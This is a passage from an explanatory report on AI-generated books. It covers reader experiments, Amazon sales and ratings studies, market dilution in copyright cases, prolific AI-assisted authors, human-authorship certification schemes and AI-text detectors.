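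Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when many British adults had heard little about generative AI. People who first read a short explanation of the technology gave the labelled article a smaller penalty. If familiarity has the same effect outside the experiment, the penalty for routine informative text may shrink as AI becomes more common. The penalty for a letter of sympathy is likely to last longer, because the reader wants to know that somebody cared enough to write it.

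### When nobody says who wrote it

Other experiments remove the labels and compare how readers respond to the texts. In the best-known early one, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh showed readers in 2024 a mixture of poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers were slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, because they often took the AI's poems for human ones, and they rated the AI's poems more highly. Most of them knew little about poetry. Porter and Machery suspected that they preferred the AI's poems because they were easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

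Haverals and Martin combined the two methods in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2025). They used *Exercises in Style*, in which Queneau, the author of the cut-up sonnets, tells the same dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of these in English translation and asked GPT-4 to rewrite the plainest version in each style, with one line of instruction and no second attempts. Then 556 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the style.

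With no labels, readers chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time. They chose it 47.8 percent of the time with accurate labels, and 61.5 percent when Haverals and Martin swapped the labels so that Queneau's work appeared as the machine's. The labels therefore moved the choice by up to 13.7 percentage points. Accurate labels erased GPT-4's modest lead but did not give Queneau a clear win. Queneau's fame may explain part of the effect, since the human label was "by Queneau" and not just a statement that a person had written the passage. The translation may also have put Queneau at a disadvantage.

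Thirteen AI models given the same task were more biased than people against writing labelled as AI-generated. They chose GPT-4's passage about half the time without labels, but only 29.8 percent of the time with accurate labels. A publisher or competition that uses a model to screen submissions might therefore penalise disclosure of AI use more heavily than a human reader would.

GPT-4 was an old model by the time this experiment ended in June 2025, and its makers had not trained it to write like Queneau. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested more carefully prepared AI in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They had AI models and writers with postgraduate training write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them trained writers, compared the passages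 without knowing the source.

When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on one author's complete works at a time. After that, the experts preferred the AI's passages for fidelity to the author's style and, by a smaller margin, for the quality of the writing. The median cost was $81 per author. The experts' reversal is strong evidence against the idea that good readers will always prefer human prose, at least in short passages. But imitating an existing author is easier than writing original work, and a model is unlikely to lose track of the plot in 450 words.

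Expertise helps more with detection when it comes from using language models. Murray and Tersigni report that highly trained teachers of writing could not reliably tell AI essays from human ones. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer found in 2025 that people who often used language models for their own writing were much better at it. The majority verdict of five such people was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They had learned to recognise patterns in the models' writing, such as frequently used words and tidy endings, which a teacher who rarely uses a chatbot has had less chance to notice.

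These readers were judging articles written in the ordinary style of commercial models. A novelist who fine-tunes a model on her own books would remove many of the clues, and newer models may leave fewer. For most readers and most short texts, the label is therefore the only sign of who wrote the text, and its value depends on whether buyers can believe it.

### What a decisive experiment would need

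In experiments, readers rate short fiction and poetry around 6 percent lower on average when they think AI wrote it, and they think markedly less of a person who used AI for a private letter. Nobody has yet shown that readers pay more for human prose, though a premium of 5 or 10 percent could still exist. On a $10 ebook that would be 50 cents or a dollar, which matters to an author but may not protect her from rivals who can profitably charge $3.

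If bids vary as much as they did in Karim's experiment, a researcher comparing two groups would need about 1,200 participants to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent premium, and about 5,000 to detect a 5 percent premium.

*Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan that a team of economists registered before collecting the bids, describes a better test than most, though not with books. The team auctions art prints and mugs with a haiku printed on them. Some of the haiku are old human ones and the others are by Claude. First, volunteers estimate the chance that a person made each item, and the team keeps only items with an average guess close to 50 percent. Other volunteers then say what they would pay, so that the team can match human and AI items of similar appeal. The real bidders are told truthfully whether their items are human or AI work. They bid in groups of four with £12 each, in ten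 rounds, one of which counts. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so it makes sense to bid honestly for much the same reason as in Karim's example.

TUHH's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announced a working paper in July by Tom Lane, Harry Pickard, Matthew Walker and Timo Heinrich on human-made and AI-generated work in two domains, probably these two. The design has advantages, because people risk their own money and nobody has to lie to them. But each bidder sees only human items or only AI items, so the design cannot show whether people value human work more when they can compare it with AI work. Someone buying a mug may also care more about the mug than about whether the work on it is human-made.

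For books, the experiment would have to take place in a shop. An online bookseller could vary the price of a human-written novel at random and tell only half of its visitors that a person wrote it. It could do the same with an AI-generated novel, labelled as such, and show some visitors the two side by side to test for the contrast effect. Each label would be true, and the sales would show how much the labels changed demand at each price. The bookseller would need far more people than a laboratory does, because most visitors to a book's page don't buy it.

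A study should also record whether readers return to the same author. A reader who has paid for one novel by a person may look for her next one or go to hear her speak, and measuring a single purchase would miss this. Abel and Johnson sold their readers the second half of one story, when the author probably matters least.

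## What has happened to sales and earnings in the book market

Half of Abel and Johnson's readers knew that GPT-4 had written their story, but Amazon shoppers rarely know whether a book is AI-generated, because the company does not publish what publishers declare about their use of AI. Since 2023, human-written and AI-generated books have therefore competed for sales on a site where buyers mostly cannot tell them apart. Two research teams have measured the results and agree that AI books are numerous and on average do worse than human ones, but they seem to disagree about whether human authors have suffered.

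### Three times as many new books

The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel used Amazon's search page to count the new English-language ebooks released each month in 30 categories. In the latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they report that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives the totals as about 100,000 a month before the rise and more than 300,000 at the end of it. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, monthly releases grew ninefold for travel books, fivefold for self-help and threefold for romance, but by less than a third for literature and fiction.

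Researchers ran the 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books released on Amazon through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It found AI text in 23 percent of the books released in 2023, 34 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025. The number of new releases offers a rough check on these results. Amazon added about 107,000 books a month in 2022. If every book above that number came from AI, AI books would make up 64 percent of a month with 300,000 releases. The detected share for late 2025 was just over 60 percent.

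The same figures imply that the number of human-written books released each year stayed about the same. Subtracting the AI share leaves roughly 1.35 million releases in 2023, 1.22 million in 2024 and 1.45 million in 2025, compared with 1.29 million books of all kinds in 2022.

Readers used the AI books much less than the human-written ones. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales data, so they counted each book's ratings, which tracked sales fairly closely in an older set of Amazon data. The human-written books in their detection sample averaged about 82 ratings and the AI books about 6. After they adjusted for category, month of release and time on sale, AI books still received 61 percent fewer ratings. AI books also had lower star ratings (4.22 against 4.46) and cost about half as much.

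Most of this gap comes from differences in who uses AI. Authors who had published nothing before 2023 used it in more than 40 percent of their books, and returning authors in about 10 percent. Among the returning authors, those whose earlier books had done worst used it most. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the ones with AI text received about 35 percent fewer ratings in 2023 and 29 percent fewer in 2025. An author who starts using AI can therefore expect to lose some readers, but far fewer than the raw averages suggest, and the loss seems to be shrinking.

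### How much readers gained

Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, measures how much they benefit from a market. Reimers and Waldfogel inferred each book's appeal from the number of people who rated it, then calculated how much surplus readers would have lost if the AI books of a given year had never appeared. The loss would have been 0.4 percent of consumer surplus in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025.

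The 2025 figure depends on how readily readers swap one book for another. If they do so easily, an extra book adds little, and the gain falls to 3.2 percent. If their tastes are more particular, it rises to 9.8 percent. In the latest version, the two economists describe the gain only as modest, which seems fair for a year in which publishers released well over twice as many books as in 2022.

The gain came from the larger number of books. NBER describes an earlier version of the calculation, in which consumer surplus would have fallen by 13 percent if average quality had dropped to that of the new books and the number of books had stayed the same. Because there were nearly twice as many books, it rose by about 5 percent instead. The 200 most-read new titles in each category and month were no more widely read than before, and readers gained from the titles ranked below them.

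A model of this kind can never show that extra books hurt readers, because it adds up the appeal of every book on offer, and an unwanted book adds almost nothing to the total. It leaves out the time people spend looking past bad books. It also assumes that the same human-written books would have been available at the same prices without AI. The true gain could be smaller than 7 percent, and some readers may not have gained at all.

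### Self-published novels matched to their sales

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, had better financial data and studied a narrower part of the market. One of the five biggest publishers gave them its daily data on Amazon sales and prices. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction from January 2023 to March 2026, leaving out titles that had hardly ever sold. They obtained the full text of each book from its author, from a library or by buying it. That left 14,419 books, mostly romances, none of which came with a disclosure to buyers about whether it contained AI text.

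The researchers ran every chapter through the AI-text detector Pangram and sorted the books by the share of passages it flagged. Books with more than 25 percent flagged, which they call substantial AI text, made up 20.0 percent of titles but only 12.1 percent of sales and 11.3 percent of revenue around their launch. Books with no flagged passages made up 62.9 percent of titles and 72.5 percent of revenue, so the average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. Books with more than half their passages flagged did worse still, making up 15.0 percent of titles and 7.1 percent of revenue.

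Those shares cover the whole period, but the share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about a fifth by the second quarter of 2026. By then these books made up 31 percent of the newcomers to the top 25 in each genre. Few such books sold well, but one earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year.

This is a smaller share of AI books than Reimers and Waldfogel found, mainly because they counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in the preview. If novels with only a few flagged passages are included, 37 percent of Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample contains AI text, compared with the 40 percent that Reimers and Waldfogel's yearly figures give for 2023 to 2025.

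### The arithmetic of dilution

Market dilution is a fall in earnings per work that occurs when the number of works grows faster than spending. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared book sales in the first quarters of 2023 and 2026. The number of sampled books that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while copies sold grew 7.3-fold and revenue 8.9-fold.

Suppose that 100 of the books had sales in the first of these quarters and earned $1,000 each, or $100,000 together. Three years later, 1,920 books would share $890,000, or about $464 each, a fall of 54 percent. Copies sold per book fell even further, by 62 percent, as readers spread their purchases over far more titles. Revenue per copy rose by about 22 percent, whereas in the century after Gutenberg abundance made each book much cheaper.

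*‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents these multiples, the most quoted result of the research, as evidence that AI books came at the expense of revenue. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sample contains no book published before 2023. Every title in it was therefore new at the start, when novels usually sell best, and most were old three years later.

Average earnings per book can fall as older titles accumulate, even if no author is worse off than earlier ones. If authors publish 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one, the average in the first quarter is $1,000. In the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 novels earn $220,000 between them, or $169 each. The number of books has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold. Some of the 54 percent fall must have come about in this way, but nobody can tell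 how much from the quarterly totals.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids the problem. They compared what books released in 2023 and 2025 earned from advance orders and their first 90 days on sale. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no detected AI text. The second result matters more because an influx of poor sellers can lower the overall average, but it cannot explain why books with no detected AI text also earned less.

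Revenue per human-written book rose by 35 percent in one genre, fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI had reached this genre later and to a lesser extent than the others, and the researchers take the contrast as a sign that AI caused the losses elsewhere. One genre is weak evidence for that, and fantasy may also have gained from the enormous success of Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing* in 2023.

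The timing gives a little more support to the argument that AI is diluting the market. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when total releases grew only 5 percent by Reimers and Waldfogel's count, and fell in 2025, when releases grew 67 percent.

Two of the researchers have suggested explanations. Dhillon told Rogelberg that most AI books are poor but some are good enough to rank highly, and the extra competition hurts everyone else. Chakrabarty blamed Amazon's recommendations. He said a little-known author's novel used to appear beside similar books, but AI-generated titles that match the same search terms now take that space. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it and cannot see how Amazon's recommendations work.

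### Why the two studies disagree about authors

Reimers and Waldfogel find that AI has not displaced established authors. They followed writers who had published their first book between 2010 and 2022, in eight smaller categories such as women sleuths and world history, and adjusted for the usual decline in authors' output over their careers. These writers released as many books as before until the middle of 2023 and more from 2024 onwards. In the latest version, they also report that the writers' output of books without AI text stayed level, so the extra books contained AI text.

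| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which books? | Ebooks of every kind on Amazon, 2020 to 2025 | Self-published genre fiction with some sales, January 2023 to March 2026 |
| What did the detector read? | A 1,000-word preview | The full text |
| What counted as an AI book? | Any AI text in the preview | More than 25 percent of passages |
| How did they measure success? | Number of ratings | Sales multiplied by price |
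| What happened to human authors? | They released as many books as before | They earned less per book in seven of eight genres |

Both findings can be true. A novelist who used to publish two books a year at $5,000 each and now publishes three at $3,500 has not been displaced, but she writes 50% more books for only $500 more a year. Steady output is a poor guide to writers' future, as it was to the scribes'. Neither team added up what any writer earned in a year.

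Artists have reacted differently. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing illustrations. Artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back their uploads more than others. They also began avoiding the tags that AI pictures used and drawing a wider range of characters. Authors may be slower to respond because novels take months to write, or because established authors have readers who look for them by name.

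The findings still differ, because Reimers and Waldfogel also found that the readership of the average human-written book held steady. The most likely explanation is that they studied a much bigger market, including cookbooks, histories and novels from the large publishing houses, whose buyers have seldom considered an AI book as an alternative. AI books compete most directly in self-published romance, where many readers subscribe to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's monthly ebook service, and can try an unknown author at no extra cost. In genres where a larger share of books is in Kindle Unlimited, human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books in both sales and revenue.

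The measures also differ. A book released in late 2025 had only a few months to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel had to project how many it would have after six years. Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales data do not separate purchases from Kindle Unlimited reading. They calculated revenue by multiplying copies sold by price, which could differ considerably from what authors received.

Pangram's maker reports that, on test texts, the detector wrongly flags about 4 in 10,000 human texts and misses about 14 in 10,000 AI ones. If a novel contains 200 passages and the detector wrongly flags human passages at the same rate, about 8 percent of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage. Some of the 17 percent of novels classified as having only a little AI text may therefore have none. False flags hardly affect the main group, because a human novel would need more than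 50 of them to be included.

Because Reimers and Waldfogel's data rely only on each book's preview, a book whose author wrote the opening chapter herself and left the rest to a model would be counted as human-written. A producer can also edit a whole AI-generated book until the detector no longer recognises it. If such books sell badly, they would lower the average for books with no detected AI text, and some of the apparent loss to human authors would really be the poor sales of disguised AI books. Nobody knows how many such books there are.

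All of this evidence is observational. Self-published authors' earnings could also have fallen because readers had less to spend or because more people were writing books without AI. Dilution has probably cost human authors of self-published genre fiction some income, but the evidence that it has affected other kinds of authors is weak.

### Dilution in the courts

A great deal of money in American copyright suits depends partly on what has happened to book sales and earnings. AI companies copied millions of books to train their models, mostly without permission, and they defend this as fair use, an exception that allows some copying. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair, including its effect on the market for the copied work. Traditionally, they asked whether people would buy the copy instead of the original. A language model rarely reproduces a plaintiff's novel, but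 it can help other people write thousands of competing books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued the owner of Facebook for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 but said that the authors had made the wrong argument. He thought that market dilution would defeat the fair-use defence in many cases if plaintiffs could prove it, but he said these authors had barely given the issue "lip service". He reasoned that AI books would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie but might stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

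William Alsup, another judge in the same district, had dismissed the dilution argument two days earlier in a case against Anthropic, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competitors. Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can produce countless books with almost no effort. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle the case, and Rogelberg reports that a judge approved a sum of that size in July 2026. The payment was for books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the settlement did not resolve the question of dilution.

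Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright law professor Jane Ginsburg, wrote with these cases in mind. Their evidence helps to answer Chhabria's first question, whether human and AI books compete in the same market, and it goes some way towards showing that the competition costs human authors money. An AI company could still make three good replies. The evidence of losses is correlational. It concerns self-published authors, whereas most of the well-known plaintiffs have traditional publishers. And, as the researchers point out, copyright law punishes copying, not competition. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might flood the market just as thoroughly, and authors would then have the same losses but no copyright claim.

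Researchers also looked for links between successful AI books and existing ones. They searched for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes of Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 45.0 percent of the text of the 50 highest-earning AI books and 37.7 percent of the equivalent human ones, but only 19.1 percent of novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. This does not show that a model copied any particular book, and much of the overlap is probably due to genre, since popular fiction by humans scores nearly as high.

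Critics of Chhabria's theory argue in Lawfare that judges should not presume harm, because new media have often enlarged the market for older works and sometimes made them more valuable. That is true of radio and recorded music in the long run, but it does not help a novelist whose sales have already fallen. Judges should decide the question on evidence, which is now starting to become available.

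### Coral Hart's 371 titles

The best-known producer of AI-generated novels is a South African who uses the name Coral Hart. She had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI before she spent three months in early 2025 learning to use it. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) reports that she has since produced 371 titles, many of them romances, which is about one every 40 hours.

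She decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system then drafts the whole book. She uses ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for structure and Grok for sex scenes. The draft goes back through AI twice, first for larger editorial problems and then for slips such as a character whose eyes change colour. A human proofreader then corrects it and removes what she calls "AI tells". Under Amazon's rules the text counts as AI-generated, although the ideas are hers.

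Hart says she has sold over a million copies and earned more than $1 million so far in 2026. The first figure is her own estimate and is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a press report from February 2026 that she had sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 romances, or about 250 each. To reach a million by October, she would have had to sell nearly twenty times as many copies in eight months as in all of the previous year, unless the new total also counts audiobooks, Kindle Unlimited reading or her older books. She also teaches courses and is about to sell software for AI authors, so she benefits from appearing successful.

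Even so, her income is not implausible. One of the 15 pen names that earned most from AI books in the sample made $1.7 million in a year from eight titles, before Amazon took its share. A million dollars spread over 371 titles is about $2,700 each. A novelist who spent a year on each book could not live on that, but someone who needs only two days can earn a very good living.

Most authors who take up AI do not become as prolific as Coral Hart. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors after their first book with substantial AI text, and fewer than half published another such book. Of the 385 who did, 287 increased their monthly output, and the busiest quarter of them produced 60 percent of the further AI books. The true concentration is probably higher, since one person can publish under many names. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026),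 quoting the *Guardian*, says that Hart has 21 pen names.

Hart's defence is that readers return bad books. Kindle Unlimited partly supports this, because Amazon pays its authors for pages read, and a book that people abandon in the second chapter earns almost nothing. A reader who finishes one of her romances presumably enjoyed it. But this does not answer the complaint of authors who have lost sales, because an enjoyable book can still take readers from other authors.

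### What writers earn

Surveys of authors give a gloomier picture than the sales figures. In Collett's survey of 258 British novelists, 39 percent said that generative AI had already reduced their income and 85 percent expected it to in future, according to the University of Cambridge. Just over half thought AI would probably replace their work entirely. Two-thirds considered romance authors "extremely threatened", and about six in ten said the same of thriller and crime writers. These are the genres in which Chakrabarty and colleagues found AI books gaining ground.

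The novelists were reporting their own impressions, and people who feel threatened by AI may be quicker to blame it for a bad year. Authors' incomes were also falling long before ChatGPT. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, found in 2022 that people who wrote for a living earned a median of £7,000 a year from writing, down from £12,330 in 2006. Some of what novelists now attribute to AI may be a continuation of that decline.

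But their explanation is reasonable. Many pointed to the loss of other work that pays for the time to write novels. Few novelists live on royalties alone, and many also write advertising copy, translate or edit. Freelance postings for that kind of work have fallen since ChatGPT's release. A novelist could therefore lose a good part of her income without selling fewer books, and the loss would not show up in either of the two studies of Amazon.

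Freelance work also differs from the book trade in that buyers of commercial copy have knowingly accepted AI text, while buyers of novels have mostly not had the choice. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for a product description knows a machine wrote it, and he prefers it to paying a writer.

### Competing without a label

On Amazon, AI books receive 61 percent fewer ratings and have a fifth of sales in their part of the market. Most of their readers did not know how the books were made, so these figures show how well AI-generated novels do when readers take them for ordinary ones. They do not show whether readers reject AI writing or do not care whether a book is AI-generated.

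The poor average sales of AI-written books therefore come from weaker books, unknown authors with no following, and perhaps off-putting covers and blurbs, rather than from the kind of disclosure penalty psychologists measure. Nor does the growing share of sales show that readers accept AI writing, since some who object to it on principle may have bought these novels without knowing how they were written.

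Nobody can say with confidence how labels would change these numbers. Ratings in experiments fell by about 6 percent when people were told that AI had written a text, and a loss of that size would barely slow producers who can publish a book every two days. Labels could matter much more if a minority of readers refused to buy AI books, especially if Amazon let shoppers filter them out. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that AI books benefit from not being labeled, but say that they have no data to test this. Amazon does, since it holds both the declarations of AI use and the sales records, though some declarations may be false.

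AI-generated novels cannot become a separate category with its own prices, as photographs did, until buyers can tell them from other novels. Their producers have little reason to want buyers to know. Hart mentions AI only where a sales platform requires it, so most of her readers have not known that her books were made with it. She has asked about people who turn against a book when they learn how it was made, "do you hate it, or do you hate AI?" Slashdot reports that she advises other authors to say nothing unless the law forces them to, because those who admit using AI receive death threats.

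## Can human authorship be proved to a buyer?

If producers of AI-generated novels follow Coral Hart's advice and say nothing, human authors who want buyers to see a difference will have to say that their books are human-written. A scribe did not have this problem, because anyone could see the pen strokes. A text file holds the same characters whoever chose them, so a buyer has to rely on something else, such as the author's word, a record of how the author worked, a program that looks for traces of a language model in the prose, or a hidden mark that the model's maker puts there. Authors' organisations have mostly chosen the author's word.

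### Labels that rest on a promise

The Authors Guild started its "Human Authored" certification for members in January 2025 and opened it in early 2026 to anyone with a book published in the United States. Authors prove their identity, sign a licence agreement stating that a person wrote the text, and pay $10 a title if they are not members. The Guild gives them a logo for the cover and a registration number that readers can look up in a public database. According to Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* (2026), more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles when the programme expanded.

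The Authors Guild does not examine the books that carry its Human Authored mark. Its *Human Authored FAQ* explains that the Guild knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It compares the system to a publishing contract, in which the author guarantees that the work is original and the publisher takes the author's word for it. An author who lies to the Guild breaks the licence, infringes its trademark and may have to pay significant damages.

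The comparison is legally fair, but a publisher is in a stronger position than a reader because it has dealt with the author and can sue to recover a large advance. Someone who has bought a $5 ebook has no contract with the author and would never go to court over it. She depends on the Guild to catch liars, and the Guild depends largely on reports from the public. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* quotes the organiser of another certification scheme on the same difficulty: "I cannot control if people lie".

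Britain's Society of Authors launched a partner scheme at the London Book Fair in March 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, the scheme is open only to members, covers only text and relies on a signed declaration. By September more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books, according to Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026). Older titles are eligible if they were published since 2020.

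The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November with a scheme that is also for members' books published since 2020, on the grounds that machine-written books were almost unknown before then. For now it accepts only books with a single author. The union's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the union cannot advise on whether a particular book qualifies, so authors have to judge for themselves. John Degen, who helped to set up the scheme, writes in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that close to a hundred authors had registered by the morning after the launch. He says the declaration he signed for his own crime novel is "about a promise", and does not claim that the logo proves anything.

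The American and British totals come to about 7,000 books, while Amazon was adding about 10,000 new ebooks a day in late 2025. Nearly all books by human authors therefore have no label, and a shopper can't conclude anything from a missing one. If most human authors signed up, an unlabelled book would look suspicious, which would be hard on writers who object to labelling or do not belong to the right organisation.

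### Checking how a book was written

Books By People, a British company, began in October 2025 by certifying publishers after reviewing their editorial practices and some sample titles. Publishers Weekly (2025) named four small British publishers as founding partners and reported that *Telenovela*, a novel by Gonzalo C. Garcia, would be the first to carry the company's stamp. Esme Dennys, a co-founder, said at the time that the company had rejected AI-detection software because such software made mistakes and was too easy to deceive.

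The company now reviews each book as well. Books by People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* lists the evidence: accounts of how the author created the book, the manuscript's history, and "signature analysis". Reviewers also use specialised analysis tools, according to yam News' *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on a *WIRED* report. Using these tools seems to be a partial retreat from Dennys's 2025 position, although software that supports a human reviewer is less dangerous than software that decides alone.

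In November 2025, the company applied to register its fingerprint-like logo as a certification mark. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026) published the application in July, and *WIRED* reported the registration on 7 October. The office approved the mark and the rules for using it but does not check the books. By October, five publishers had joined and expected to issue the first books with the registered mark by the end of 2026.

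| | Authors Guild | Society of Authors | Writers' Union of Canada | Books By People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI use is allowed? | Spelling and grammar, research, outlining "only at a very high level" | Spelling and grammar, research, brainstorming, planning | Spelling and grammar, research, brainstorming, outlining | Spelling and formatting |
| Who decides whether a book qualifies? | The author | The author | The author | The company |
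| On what evidence? | Signed agreement and identity check | Signed declaration | Signed declaration | Author's account, drafts, analysis of the text |
| How many books? | 5,000 by March 2026 | Over 2,000 by September 2026 | Close to 100 authors overnight in November 2026 | First books with the registered mark due by the end of 2026 |

The differences matter for a book like the detective novel described earlier, whose author used AI at every stage. At first she only took a plot from a model and wrote her own outline. The British and Canadian schemes would apparently accept a book written this way. Books By People would probably refuse it, because under its definition, quoted in Rare Book Monthly, structure and character originate with the author. The Guild allowed AI outlining quite freely in an earlier version of its FAQ, but now says that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside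 the spirit of its scheme, even if none of the model's words appear in the book.

The 8,000 words the novelist kept from the model's draft would disqualify the novel with all four organisations. The chapters she had a model tighten would also disqualify it under the Guild's rules, which exclude any AI editing that appreciably changes the text. All four organisations would accept a final spelling check by a model.

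Critics have mostly complained that the rules are too lax. Lit Hub's James Folta was disappointed that the Guild allowed brainstorming and outlining with AI. Waring (2026), in *Should we label books as written by humans?*, asks whether a book planned by AI can still count as human, and finds the British rule "deeply disturbing". Stricter rules would suit these critics but would be harder to enforce. A model's sentences may leave traces in a finished book, but a plot suggested by a chatbot looks the same as one the author thought of herself.

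### When a false label pays

A label is useful to buyers if it costs honest authors much less than dishonest ones. Suppose it adds $500 to a novel's earnings, and an author who lies and is caught loses $20,000 in damages and legal fees. Lying then pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 2.5 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but a liar who edits the generated text and tells no one probably runs little risk of being caught.

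The Guild also lets each author certify only ten titles a year without special permission, so someone with 371 books, as Hart has, would need about 37 years to certify them all. The identity check makes it harder to get round the limit with pen names. The scheme is therefore better at keeping out people who upload hundreds of books than at stopping a novelist who has a model write some chapters.

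Experiments have not shown that readers pay noticeably more for human writing, so there may be little to gain now from lying about who wrote a text. If a "human-written" label became valuable enough to support authors' incomes, people would also have more reason to fake it.

### Austrian publishers choose a contract

Publishers in Austria decided against a blanket AI-free label, which they told the news agency APA was unworkable. They adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Publishers in Belgium are still considering a no-AI mark.

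A blanket label is probably difficult to use because it must be true of everything done to a book, including work the publisher never saw. A translator may have used a model for a first draft, or a freelance copy editor may have used one to smooth the prose. In a contract, a publisher can ask about each use separately and then decide which ones it objects to. The contract also makes the person most likely to know the answer responsible for giving it.

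Many American publishing contracts already contain a similar clause. The Authors Guild's *AG Updates AI Best Practices for Writers* says that authors who include AI-generated text in a manuscript without disclosing it may breach their promise that the work is original. But readers do not see these contracts. A disclosure clause protects the publisher's investment, and it helps buyers only if the publisher tells them what it learns or rejects the book.

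### *Shy Girl* and Jerry Falade

The publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* from future publication in March 2026 over concerns that she had written it with AI. Ballard denies this but, according to Waring, says that an editor she worked with when she first self-published the book had used some AI. If so, an author could sign a declaration in good faith and still be wrong. Schemes that rely on the author's knowledge of her own process cannot reliably prevent this, although an author can reduce the risk by asking her editor.

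The dispute over Jerry Falade's first crime novel ended without anyone establishing how he wrote it. Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, had a two-book deal with Minotaur Books, reportedly worth $2.4 million, after fourteen publishers bid, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), an essay on a technology blog. On 29 July his agents at Europa Content withdrew the manuscript. One agent, Marc Gerald, said the agency had asked Falade about AI while it was offering the book to publishers and could no longer substantiate what he had told it. The agency also indicated that parts of his account had changed.

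Falade denies that AI wrote the novel. He says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages that show how it developed, and that he used a model on his own computer only for research. "No one asked me anything," he said of the period when the rumours spread. He also objected to what he saw as an assumption that a Black writer's successful book could not be his own work. Degen similarly criticises people who run other writers' prose through detectors, saying that much of this effort has been aimed at new authors of colour.

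A publisher has a commercial as well as a moral reason to want proof, since American copyright does not cover wording generated by a model. Macmillan, which owns Minotaur, would have been paying for an exclusive right without knowing how much of the text it covered. But such a withdrawal looks like a finding of guilt to outsiders, and Falade had no tribunal to submit his drafts to.

Drafts are good but not conclusive evidence of human authorship. A writer who works by hand, or who saves over the same file every day, may have little to show even though she wrote every word. A cheat can ask a model for a rough first version and a list of revisions, then type them in over several months. Perhaps the best argument for asking to see drafts is that faking them this way takes a lot of trouble, and people use models in large part to save time.

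Accusations of invented quotations are easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a person said a sentence. *The New York Times* found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about AI, and Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors, which he called accidental. No similar check exists for a line of description in a novel, which may be why accusers turn to software.

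### How detectors work

A detector is usually an AI model trained on many examples of human and machine text to tell them apart. A simple version gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in machine text than in human text. It adds up the weights of the words in a passage and labels the passage machine-made if the total is above a chosen threshold. Commercial detectors also use features such as sentence rhythm and how predictable each word is.

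In an experiment described by SmarterArticles, Minerva Suvanto and colleagues cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about a hundred words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one without changing the main details. Their programs, which counted single words, told the originals from the rewrites with 93 to 98 percent accuracy. The 119 people who saw pairs of excerpts for 90 seconds each gave 297 correct answers out of 595, no better than guessing.

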